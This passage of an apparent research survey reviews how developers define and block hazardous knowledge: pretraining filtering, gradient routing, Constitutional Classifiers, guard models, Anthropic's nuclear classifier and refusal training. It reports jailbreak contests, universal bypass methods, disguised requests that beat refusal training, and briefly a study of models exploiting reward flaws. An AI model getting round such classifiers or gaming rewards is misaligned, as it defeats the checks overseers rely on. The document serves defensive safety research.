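The reserved part could also let a company get the two versions O'Brien wanted from a single training run, a full one for approved biologists and a reduced one for everybody else. The main SGTM configuration would serve the biologists badly, because even before deletion the model had learned biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less computing. With looser masking, that figure was 30% before deletion and 88% after, somewhat below the 95% for filtering. GRAM is designed for this use,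 and in tests with complete labels its performance was close to that of separately filtered models, both with and without the extra subjects.

### Training against the target as well

*DETER* adds gradient ascent to document filtering. It removes the most medical documents, which make up 20% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text. The ordinary training in between seems to repair much of the damage that gradient ascent does to general abilities.

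The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much the loss on correct answers rose compared with an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of PubMed articles each model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles.

| Method | Medical questions | Biology questions | PubMed tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
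| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made relearning take about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone, up from three times in the smallest model. Its effect on biology was fairly small. But 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, is far too little text to teach a model medicine, so the document-filtered model probably caught up so fast by learning the style and layout of PubMed articles. Part of suppression's advantage may come from slowing that learning. At the end of the relearning test, the suppressed model was still behind the document-filtered model on medical questions, but the token-filtered model had caught up with the document-filtered one. These token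 counts can't be compared with those of Shilov and colleagues, who used other models and texts.

A medical document that the classifier misses stays in the ordinary training text and is also absent from the texts that the model trains against. Suppression can then help only if its effect spreads beyond those texts. The effect does spread beyond the chosen web pages, since the model also got worse at PubMed articles and exam questions, but those cover the same broad subject. *DETER* did not vary the quality of the classifier or leave a branch of medicine out of the suppressed texts, and it lists missed subdomains among its unresolved questions. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the model loses that document and may also train against it.

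### Model size and natural boundaries

The largest models in these experiments are small by current standards, and greater scale could make filtering more or less effective. Shilov and colleagues fear that larger models may learn more from each missed document. Yet filtering had a greater effect on larger models in Rathi and Radford's experiments, even though their classifier made errors. Roland and colleagues saw a similar increase up to 5 billion parameters, using complete labels. They suggest that small models improve at a subject mostly by learning general language, while larger ones improve by learning the subject itself from the text that filtering removes. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in models capable enough to learn a dangerous skill from a handful of missed samples.

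There is less evidence on how gradient routing scales with model size. Shilov and colleagues measured leakage only in models of up to 64 million parameters, and Roland and colleagues tried partial labels only at 800 million. Shilov and colleagues also did not test mixtures of experts, a design used in many large models that sends each token through a few of many specialised blocks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts their masking to this design by confining hazardous knowledge to experts that a developer can remove.

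The choice of stand-in probably matters as much as size. Spanish is close to an ideal target for absorption because almost every sentence shows which language it is in, the two languages share few words, and any sample of Spanish stories teaches a model most of what it needs to predict the others. Medicine also has a distinctive vocabulary, but it shares much of it with biology, and Rathi and Radford had to define it to include virology and exclude epidemiology. A filter can follow that definition if the labels reflect it, but absorption depends on which texts use the same features, regardless of the definition.

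A hazardous subject may have no boundary of this kind, since the same technique can appear in a vaccine paper and in a weapons plan. An unlabelled branch of the subject would share features with the labelled hazardous texts, but also with ordinary biology, which trains the rest of the network. Whether removing the reserved part also removes that branch would depend on which overlap is stronger. The Spanish test can't settle this because its labels were omitted at random, so the labelled stories were representative of the unlabelled ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that exploit flaws in their rewards. The monitor could detect only one kind of exploit, but the other kinds stayed rare too. A comparable test for knowledge would label medical texts except those in one branch, such as cardiology.

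Labels for such a test are easy to get because existing models know medicine far better than the small models the researchers train. Rathi and Radford used annotators much more capable than their own models, and they note that this gap shrinks as models grow. A company training the most capable model yet has no stronger model to label its data, so it may have to rely on weak labels even though its model could learn more from mislabeled data than a less capable model could.

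## Constitutional Classifiers: a written description generates the examples

In the pretraining experiments, a classifier or annotator had to find the target in existing text. Sharma and colleagues instead generated examples from a constitution, the method that Chen and colleagues adapted to filter training data. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers screen conversations with Claude, one checking the user's prompts and the other the answers.

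Constitutional Classifiers withhold hazardous knowledge but do not remove it. The method depends on that knowledge, because it uses a "helpful-only" model, which will comply with any request, to generate the harmful examples.

### From rules to a learned boundary

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons and has two parts. The harmful part is short and describes the stages from acquiring restricted chemicals to delivering a weapon. It refers to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention instead of naming the chemicals. The harmless part is much longer, with entries in three groups.

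| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | The chemistry of baking, batteries, common medications |
| Harmful, but not chemistry | Counterfeiting money, running a Ponzi scheme |
| Harmless, and not chemistry | Writing a film review, purifying natural gas, scaling up farm production |

Counterfeiting counts as harmless here because these classifiers screen only for weapons content, and Claude's refusal training has to handle other harmful requests. The entries on natural gas and farming reuse words from the harmful part, such as "purification" and "scaling up", so a classifier can't treat those words as proof of a weapon.

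The helpful-only model writes questions in all of these categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another prompted model discards any refusals. The researchers then create more examples by translating and rewording these without changing their meaning, and add ordinary conversations from contractors.

The constitution defines which subjects are harmful and which are harmless, and anyone can read and amend it. An entry such as "common medications and their uses" names no drug and gives no sample question. The generator supplies these from its own knowledge, so the training examples can include many things that the constitution's writers never listed. From these examples, the classifier learns to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones on similar subjects. In preliminary experiments, the researchers identified harmless subjects that a classifier blocked too often, added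 them to the constitution and retrained the classifier, which reduced false alarms.

The answer classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. By the later part of training, the loss uses the highest estimate so far:

$$s_t = \max_{\tau \le t}\, p_\tau$$

This matches the deployed system, which permanently stops an answer once any estimate exceeds the threshold. A lower estimate in the fourth sentence therefore doesn't make up for a false alarm in the third.

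Both classifiers worked best when built from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Models already trained to be helpful and harmless made worse classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suspect that these models have already learned a different definition of harm, which may include every discussion of explosives, while the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

### Why harmless examples help catch harmful ones

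To measure what the harmless part contributes, Sharma and colleagues removed every example generated from it, leaving only the contractors' ordinary conversations as harmless training data. Including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%.

Harmless examples make a classifier better at catching harmful content, probably because the researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms below a fixed limit. Suppose a classifier meant to block medical advice has never seen harmless biology and gives biology homework a score of 0.7. To avoid blocking students, the developer must set the threshold above 0.7, which lets through any medical advice that scores 0.6. If examples of harmless biology bring the homework's score down to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.3, and the classifier catches that advice.

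The researchers also removed each of the three groups in turn. Every removal clearly reduced performance, especially for the answer classifier, but no single group mattered most for both classifiers. This makes sense if each group rules out a different shortcut. A classifier with no examples of harmless chemistry could learn to flag chemistry in general, and one with no examples of fraud or theft could learn to flag anything criminal. However, each removal also shrank the training set, and Sharma and colleagues found separately that classifiers do better with more data, so some of the loss may have come simply from having fewer examples.

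Harmless examples can also resemble the harmful categories so closely that the labels become unclear. An automated process for writing attacks had produced "benign" examples with this problem, so Sharma and colleagues left that process out when they trained the chemical-weapons classifiers.

### Protection, refusals and cost

In automated tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the classifiers blocked 95% of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% without them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

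The extra refusals mostly affect people who ask about chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers aren't capable enough to separate harmless from harmful requests in advanced chemistry.

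A broader description also produced a higher false-positive rate. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved methods with a constitution for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours testing an earlier prototype, looking for a universal method, meaning one that gets past the safeguards on nearly all questions in the field. They had ten target questions, and no submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is little evidence about the version that added 0.38 points to the refusal rate. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal method found in a bug bounty, presumably in a later contest.

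Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They kept the constitution and the generated examples, but replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. They then added a first stage that takes little compute. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations Claude already produces while answering. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

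The table compares the systems. A serious flaw is a method that got usable answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
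| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to verify. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% of what it takes to run Claude Opus 4. Refusals fell by less than it first appears. Anthropic compares the final rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, a drop of 87%, but the older design refused only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for their own comparison.

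The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Testers found one serious flaw in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and over 1,700 hours. If the final system had the same rate of flaws as the first, that many attempts would reveal 3.7 on average, but would still reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The contest's rewards and half of its questions also changed between the tests of the two systems. No tester found a universal method against the final system. Contest participants also found no universal method that got the two-stage system to fully match an unguarded model, but experts outside the contest did find universal methods against that system, using substantial effort and automated tools.

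### HaloGuard: a harmless twin for every hazard

Anthropic's constitutions cover a few kinds of weapon, whereas guard models screen for many kinds of harm at once. Guard models typically learn a fixed set of risk categories, according to *SafePyramid* (2026). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, objects that "a taxonomy labels data, it does not specify a decision boundary." The label "self-harm" fits both a message that encourages self-harm and a message from someone seeking support, so a classifier that learns only the label may block both.

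HaloGuard's constitution therefore describes both harmful and harmless content. It has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one has a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. For example, arson is paired with fire investigation. Language models wrote most of the training data from this constitution, in the style of real prompts. Of about 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a boundary, and 17% are everyday requests. The classifiers check only prompts, and their weights are public.

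The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 across seven public benchmarks. The best competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.0 with 7 billion parameters. However, HaloGuard's generator imitated prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis, and four of the seven benchmarks come from those collections. The style and subjects of those benchmarks were therefore familiar to HaloGuard, although the test prompts were new.

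On the three remaining benchmarks, HaloGuard averages 94.1 and PolyGuard-Qwen 90.9. Nearly all the models score close to 100 on two of these, and HaloGuard leads only on the third, OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where it scores 83.7 and the next-best model 81.0. This is modest support for the approach, but because the comparison is between finished products, it can't show how much the harmless twins contributed.

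PolyGuardPrompts, a test in 17 languages, consists largely of translations from WildGuard's collection. HaloGuard's generator had imitated that collection, although HaloGuard's developers also present the test as independent of their training data. The smaller HaloGuard model scored 86.1 on it, about a point below PolyGuard-Qwen. It flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages, so the boundary written in English did not carry over well to them, even though the constitution was the same. The developers blame thin coverage of those languages in the training data.

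The developers reviewed 1,420 of their models' apparent errors and concluded that 77% of the seemingly missed harms were mistakes in the benchmarks. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request for a joke about men that a benchmark had marked harmful. But they judged each case against HaloGuard's own constitution. If the constitution had left out a real kind of harm, they would have counted every miss of that kind as correct.

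### New wordings and new categories

Unlisted content that reaches a classifier may cover a listed subject in unfamiliar words, or it may belong to a subject that the constitution leaves out. *UniGuard* (2026) makes a related distinction for guard models, between a benchmark that presents conversations in an unfamiliar format and one whose policy changes the decision rule.

Sharma and colleagues' 95% figure comes from a held-out set of 5,681 attempts that use disguises absent from the classifiers' training data. But all of these attempts are based on the same ten questions about chemical weapons. The harmful part of the constitution covers nearly every stage of making and using such a weapon, so the questions almost certainly fall within its categories. The human testers likewise worked on questions from fields that their system's constitution covered. These are strong results for recognising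 a listed category in new words, but they don't show how well the classifiers would recognise a category that isn't listed.

The chemical-weapons classifiers should miss many other harms by design, because the constitution lists those harms as harmless. If the constitution doesn't mention a field, as might happen with a newly recognised kind of weapon, the classifier would have no label for it, harmful or harmless, and its score would depend on which training examples the new material most resembled. When Anthropic wanted to cover biological and nuclear weapons, it wrote a broader constitution rather than rely on such resemblance.

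The categories in HaloGuard's constitution cover requests for harmful help, so insults aimed at the chatbot fall outside them, and the classifier gives one such insult a score near zero. The developers consider this correct and left a benchmark of toxic speech out of their evaluation for the same reason. They say that covering toxic speech would take new categories, new training data and new tests.

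Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, directly tested a classifier on new categories, though it learns from labelled prompts instead of a constitution. They chose four topics at random from WildGuard's collection, removed every training example about them, and retrained the classifier. The table gives F1 scores on the four topics.

| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four |
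|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal acts | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Performance barely fell on three of the topics. These resemble topics that stayed in the training data, since the collection has a second category for harmful misinformation, and threats of violence probably have much in common with hate speech. A request to reproduce a copyrighted text, however, looks like an ordinary request for a text, and little else in the training data would mark it as unsafe. If the test prompts for each topic are all unsafe, an F1 of 62.2 means the classifier caught about 45% of the copyright prompts, down from 77%.

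The classifier also had an easier task than one trained on a narrow constitution, because its target was anything unsafe. An omitted topic still belonged to the target, and every other kind of harm in the training data had the label that topic should receive. In the chemical-weapons constitution, most other harms have the opposite label. A classifier trained on it might therefore generalize less well to an unlisted kind of weapon than this one did to copyright, unless the weapon closely resembled a chemical one.

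Once developers notice a missing category, the classifier's design affects how soon they can cover it. Constitutional Classifiers need new examples and another round of training. Some newer guard models read a written policy along with each conversation, so developers can add a category by editing the text. The prompted classifiers that did worse in Sharma and colleagues' comparison also worked from written instructions, but they were general-purpose models not trained specifically for the task. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model specifically to apply changing policies. It averaged 84.5% accuracy and an F1 of 77.9% across several benchmarks that test this ability.

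## The nuclear classifier: criteria from experts who could not share their examples

The writer of a constitution or a policy has to know where the dangerous part of a subject begins. For nuclear weapons, much of that knowledge is classified, so a company can't easily draw the line alone. In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. Like the Constitutional Classifiers, it screens conversations and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

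### What neither side could hand over

Neither of the two most direct ways to specify the target was available. The agency had to keep some of its information secret, so it could not supply a collection of hazardous documents, as the WMDP experts did with published papers. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so it could not give the agency real ones to label.

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started trying to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous information in a top secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After about a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators meant to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed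 Anthropic's staff to use it.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They generated hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, ran the classifier on them and sent the results to NNSA. NNSA staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic used their feedback to refine the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The agency did share some examples, as Anthropic says it generated the test cases from "example prompts from NNSA". The criteria reduced the need for examples but didn't remove it. A question usually reveals much less than its answer, which may be why the agency could share a few prompts. The experts could also use knowledge they couldn't pass on when they checked labels, because they could mark a label as wrong without explaining why.

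It is unclear how the classifier learned the criteria. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but Anthropic describes them only as tests. This matters because Chen and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both got better results by training classifiers on many generated examples than by giving a larger model written instructions.

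### A test with no false alarms

In the test on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed, these figures also reveal the mix of prompts:

$$\text{share of concerning prompts} = \frac{100\% - 96.2\%}{100\% - 94.8\%} = \frac{3.8\%}{5.2\%} \approx 73\%$$

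FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 220 were concerning and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless test prompts, and Anthropic took this to suggest that it would not flag legitimate teaching, medical and research conversations. But 80 prompts are too few to establish a very low error rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. If concerning conversations are rare, even a 1% error rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags.

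Anthropic doesn't say whether the final figures come from new prompts or from prompts already used to refine the classifier. If some were reused, the 94.8% detection rate is probably too optimistic, even for questions of the same kind.

### What real conversations added

Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic and soon found false alarms that the synthetic test had not predicted. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data. The restriction on sharing users' conversations may have added to this difficulty, because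 the agency's experts could not see what ordinary people ask Claude about nuclear weapons.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught some concerning content, such as prompts from the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is modest evidence, since the testers were using deliberately concerning prompts. Anthropic says the classifier performs well on real traffic but gives no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic.

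Real traffic also reveals false alarms much more readily than missed hazards, because a missed conversation isn't flagged for review. It can therefore correct criteria that are too broad, as it did with the news conversations, but a subject missing from the criteria could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Why checking the labels cannot find a missing subject

Suppose a physician who can't share patient records writes criteria for recognising medical advice. The criteria cover drugs, doses and surgery but omit physiotherapy. A model writes 300 test questions from the criteria, and a classifier built from the same criteria labels nearly all of them correctly. The physician checks the labels and agrees with them, because none of the questions is about physiotherapy.

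A careful physician might notice the omission after reading 300 questions. NNSA's staff were well placed to do the same, since they know the whole subject and had spent a year testing Claude. They could also have chosen example prompts to cover subjects that a model would leave out. But Anthropic describes them checking labels and doesn't mention a separate search for missing subjects. Some omissions may have been unavoidable, because the agency could not give people outside government any indicator that would itself reveal a secret.

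People outside the two organisations can't check how much the indicators cover, because neither has published them. By contrast, Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons constitution is public, so a chemist can read its categories and point out what is missing. Some tests have the same problem as the indicators. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle biological tasks with hidden hazards, restricts access to its full set of 107 tasks and publishes only two as examples. An outsider can learn the format from these but can't tell which hazards the other tasks cover.

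Developers could publish more about their experts without revealing the criteria. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, requires reports on tests with human graders to state the graders' qualifications. It also warns that having few graders can make scores unreliable and that how they were recruited can bias the results. Anthropic does not say how many NNSA experts checked the labels or how often they disagreed with a label. Such figures would help outsiders judge how reliable the labels are, though they wouldn't show which subjects the indicators leave out.

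Relying on one agency's secret knowledge also makes the specification hard to maintain. In early 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Department of Energy was then reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. Anthropic could presumably keep running the classifier without the agency, but it would struggle to find anyone else who could check whether the indicators still cover the right subjects. Anthropic had also planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Developers that adopted the same indicators would have the same omissions.

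### Do experts agree on where the boundary lies?

If two experts apply the same criteria differently, the boundary depends partly on whom the developer asks. There is little published evidence on how consistently experts judge hazardous text, and the NNSA project adds none.

The most detailed figures come from *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chemical and biological safety. Three experts scored 50 conversations for how well a model resisted pressure to give harmful help, and 50 answers for how harmful they were. Harmfulness was scored on four qualities worth up to 25 points each, including how complete the answer was and how easily someone could carry it out. The experts did not see which model had written the text or what score a model grader, GPT-4o-mini, had given it.

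| | Resistance to pressure | Harmfulness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Correlation between the grader's and experts' rankings | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Average score from the experts | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Average score from the model grader | 82.5 | 60.4 |

The experts agreed closely with one another, although one consistently gave lower scores. The model grader put the items in a roughly similar order but scored them much higher. This would be a serious problem for a filter, which needs a cut-off. With a harmfulness cut-off of 50, the average answer would fall below it on the experts' scores but above it on the model's. The gap varied between individual answers, and the model's harmfulness score typically ranged from 14 points below the experts' average to 50 points above it.

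The grader's errors also depended on how dangerous the text was. It came closest to the experts on the most harmful answers, so a filter based on its harmfulness scores would probably err more on mild text than on the worst. On resistance to pressure, however, it differed most from the experts in the conversations they considered most unsafe, where it rated the models far too highly. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grader to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

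Experts can disagree much more when a rubric asks for a broad judgement. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it asked experts to work through weapons scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model added nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches, and 4 means its insights matched those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Part of this gap may be due to differences between their sessions, because the experts rated scenarios they had developed with the model, not a shared set of texts. The rubric also measures how much a model helps an expert, not whether a document belongs in a forget set.

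Model graders seem to agree more closely with experts when the questions are narrower. *PRBench* (2025) uses expert rubrics to test reasoning on harmless professional subjects. For 101 tasks, two experts and several models judged whether each criterion was present in an answer. The benchmark measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.59 between the two experts and averaged about 0.60 between the best model graders and the experts. A grader answering yes or no can't score everything 20 points too high, which may explain some of the difference from *FUSE*. But the subjects and graders also differ, and a kappa of 0.59 still reflects considerable disagreement between qualified people.

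Some projects handle disagreement by keeping only what everyone accepts. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 prompts to test whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. The team first defined three levels of risk in words. The highest covers a very narrow set of catastrophic topics, the middle covers dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers ordinary biology. The lowest level also includes harmless questions about risky subjects, to mark the safe side of the boundary. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval.

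Consensus makes the labels more trustworthy, but it can also remove the cases on which experts disagree. Marshall and colleagues describe the present boundary as a gradient, and prompts that reviewers agreed on may represent the ends of that gradient better than the middle. They do not report how often reviewers disagreed before reaching consensus.

They looked for gaps in coverage, which Anthropic does not describe doing for the nuclear prompts. After the first round of writing, they compared the prompts with their list of themes, types of organism and styles of question, then wrote more prompts where there were too few. This would have caught the missing physiotherapy questions if physiotherapy had been on the list of themes, but not a theme that all the specialists had overlooked.

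### Subjects that a rubric does not name

In principle, a rubric that describes qualities instead of naming subjects is more general than a list of topics. The *FUSE* criterion of completeness, for example, applies to any chemical or biological procedure, including one that the rubric's writers had never heard of. But the grader has to know the subject well enough to tell whether a procedure is complete. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A grader with the same gaps in knowledge could misjudge an unfamiliar hazard even with a well-written rubric.

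No published study appears to show how well an expert rubric for hazardous text works on subjects it leaves out. *CRC-Screen* (2026) studies a similar problem, screening synthetic DNA orders whose proteins come from unfamiliar groups of organisms. Language models read public descriptions of the proteins and score their hazard from 0 to 1. The rubric describes the lowest scores generally, as functions with no recorded toxicity or role in disease, and adds a few examples such as collagen. It also includes an instruction to use background knowledge of protein families and official lists of dangerous agents, so an accurate score on an unfamiliar protein could come from the rubric or from the model's existing knowledge. The project's code includes two versions of the instructions without the rubric, which could help separate these explanations, but the headline results use only the version with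 the rubric.

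## Refusal learned from examples and from written policy

Classifiers such as Anthropic's nuclear one check conversations from outside the model. Developers also train the model itself to decline hazardous requests, but this training leaves any hazardous knowledge in place. As with the other methods, developers must choose between showing the model examples of what to decline and giving it the rule.

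The simplest form uses example pairs. A developer who wanted a chatbot to stop giving doses of medicines would pair a few thousand questions about doses with a reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and mix in ordinary questions with full answers. Training minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a request and $y$ is the reply paired with it. The refusals are nearly identical, so they carry no information about why the model should decline. It could learn to refuse questions about doses, questions that name a drug, or anything that sounds medical. All of these would fit the examples, but they would lead to different replies when someone asks how a vaccine works.

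Models trained this way often comply with a harmful request once someone rewords it, and *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) found that English-only training did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. In both cases, the models fail on subjects covered in training when the wording is unfamiliar. Most published tests don't measure whether refusals extend to subjects missing from the training data.

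### Does the model know more than it uses?

A refusal-trained model might answer a disguised request because it can't recognise the harm, or because training never taught it to use the relevant knowledge it has. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, tried to find out which. They trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, then repeated the training with 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones. GPT-4o wrote the training replies. The tests included plain harmful requests and four kinds of disguised request that were not in the training data.

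After the larger training run, the 8-billion-parameter model complied with 3.5% of the plain requests and an average of 61% of the disguised ones. The researchers then sampled several answers to each request and counted only the safest one. The compliance rate on disguised requests fell to 38% with 8 samples and 18% with 64. They conclude that the model has enough knowledge to handle these requests, but that refusal training doesn't reliably get the model to use it.

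This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that hardly ever refuses will still do so occasionally if it gets enough attempts. If it refused a disguised request only 5% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal in 64 samples would be

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%$$

With 8 samples, the chance would be about 34%. The measured improvement could therefore come from a model that only rarely refuses most of the disguised requests. The improvement shows that the model can refuse them, but not that it understands why it should.

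Wang and colleagues also examined the model's activations. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but disguised requests were mixed in with the harmless ones. They relate this to a standard result on how well a model copes with unfamiliar data:

$$\text{error on new requests} \;\le\; \text{error on training requests} + \text{distance} + \lambda$$

The distance measures how differently the model represents the two sets of requests, and λ is an error that training can't remove. More refusal pairs can reduce the error on the training requests without reducing the distance.

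The researchers' own method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, trains the model to reason before it answers. GPT-4o receives a harmful request together with written guidelines and produces step-by-step reasoning that ends in a refusal. Other models discard responses that ignore the guidelines or fail to refuse. The researchers then train the model to produce the same reasoning and refusal from the request alone, without the guidelines. The table gives the average share of disguised requests that succeeded.

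| Model and training | 800 harmful requests | 5,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, refusals only | 58% | 61% |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning with guidelines | 24% | 16% |
| 70 billion parameters, refusals only | 77% | 69% |
| 70 billion parameters, reasoning with guidelines | 33% | 15% |

Training on reasoning with guidelines for 800 harmful requests worked much better than training on plain refusals for 5,000, so the gain doesn't come from having more requests. However, the reasoning makes each example much longer and may transfer some of GPT-4o's judgement to the trained model.

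For simplicity, Wang and colleagues used only guidelines on how to reason, not a policy on hazardous content. The guidelines call for several steps, regular checks on progress, a safety score between 0 and 1, and a final answer that follows from the score. The gain is therefore evidence that reasoning helps, but not that describing the target does.

Some guidelines helped more than others. On one disguise, the model complied with 31.5% of requests when trained on refusals alone, and with 30% when reasoning steps were added. Adding the checks and score lowered the rate to 11%, and requiring the answer to follow from the score lowered it to 4.5%. Without that last requirement, the model sometimes gave its own reasoning a safety score of zero and then complied. On another disguise, adding only reasoning steps cut the rate from 50% to 2.5%.

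In one test, the researchers did change what the text covered, by adding a guideline to the prompt about a fifth kind of disguise that still worked. The disguise's success rate fell from 68% to 14% against the smaller reasoning model and from 58% to 4% against the larger one. Against the refusal-only models, it stayed at 96% for the smaller and fell only from 94% to 84% for the larger. A written rule seems to help much more when the model has practised reasoning from rules. But the researchers wrote this guideline after seeing which attempts succeeded, so the test doesn't show that they could have covered the disguise in advance.

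Methods without written guidelines did better still on some disguises. Wang and colleagues compared their guideline method with Representation Rerouting, which Zhu and colleagues had used for unlearning, and with a method that disturbs the model's activations during training. On the hardest of the four disguises, the guideline method let through 26% of requests, Representation Rerouting 4% and the other method 2%. The original model, which already had its developer's safety training, let through 32%.

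Reasoning did not reduce average performance in coding, mathematics and tool use. Those tests would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

### Teaching the model the policy

Developers have used written rules in safety training since at least 2022, when Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI. In that method, a model applies the principles to label answers for training, so people don't have to label each one. The final model learns from the labels without access to the principles, much as a Constitutional Classifier learns from examples without access to its constitution.

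*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the policy. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed it for the company's o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They argued that models trained only on labelled examples have to infer the rule, which takes a lot of data and produces poorly placed boundaries between requests to answer and requests to refuse.

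The method starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each training request, the developer puts the policy for that category of request into the prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought $c$ that refers to the policy, followed by an answer $y$. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor responses. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on what remains:

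$$(c, y) \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \text{policy}, x) \qquad\qquad \min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

The policy affects how the examples are written, but it isn't in the model's input during training. To reproduce the chain of thought, the model has to learn the policy and recall the parts relevant to each request. Reinforcement learning follows, with rewards from a grader that has access to the policy. People write the policy but don't have to write or label the answers.

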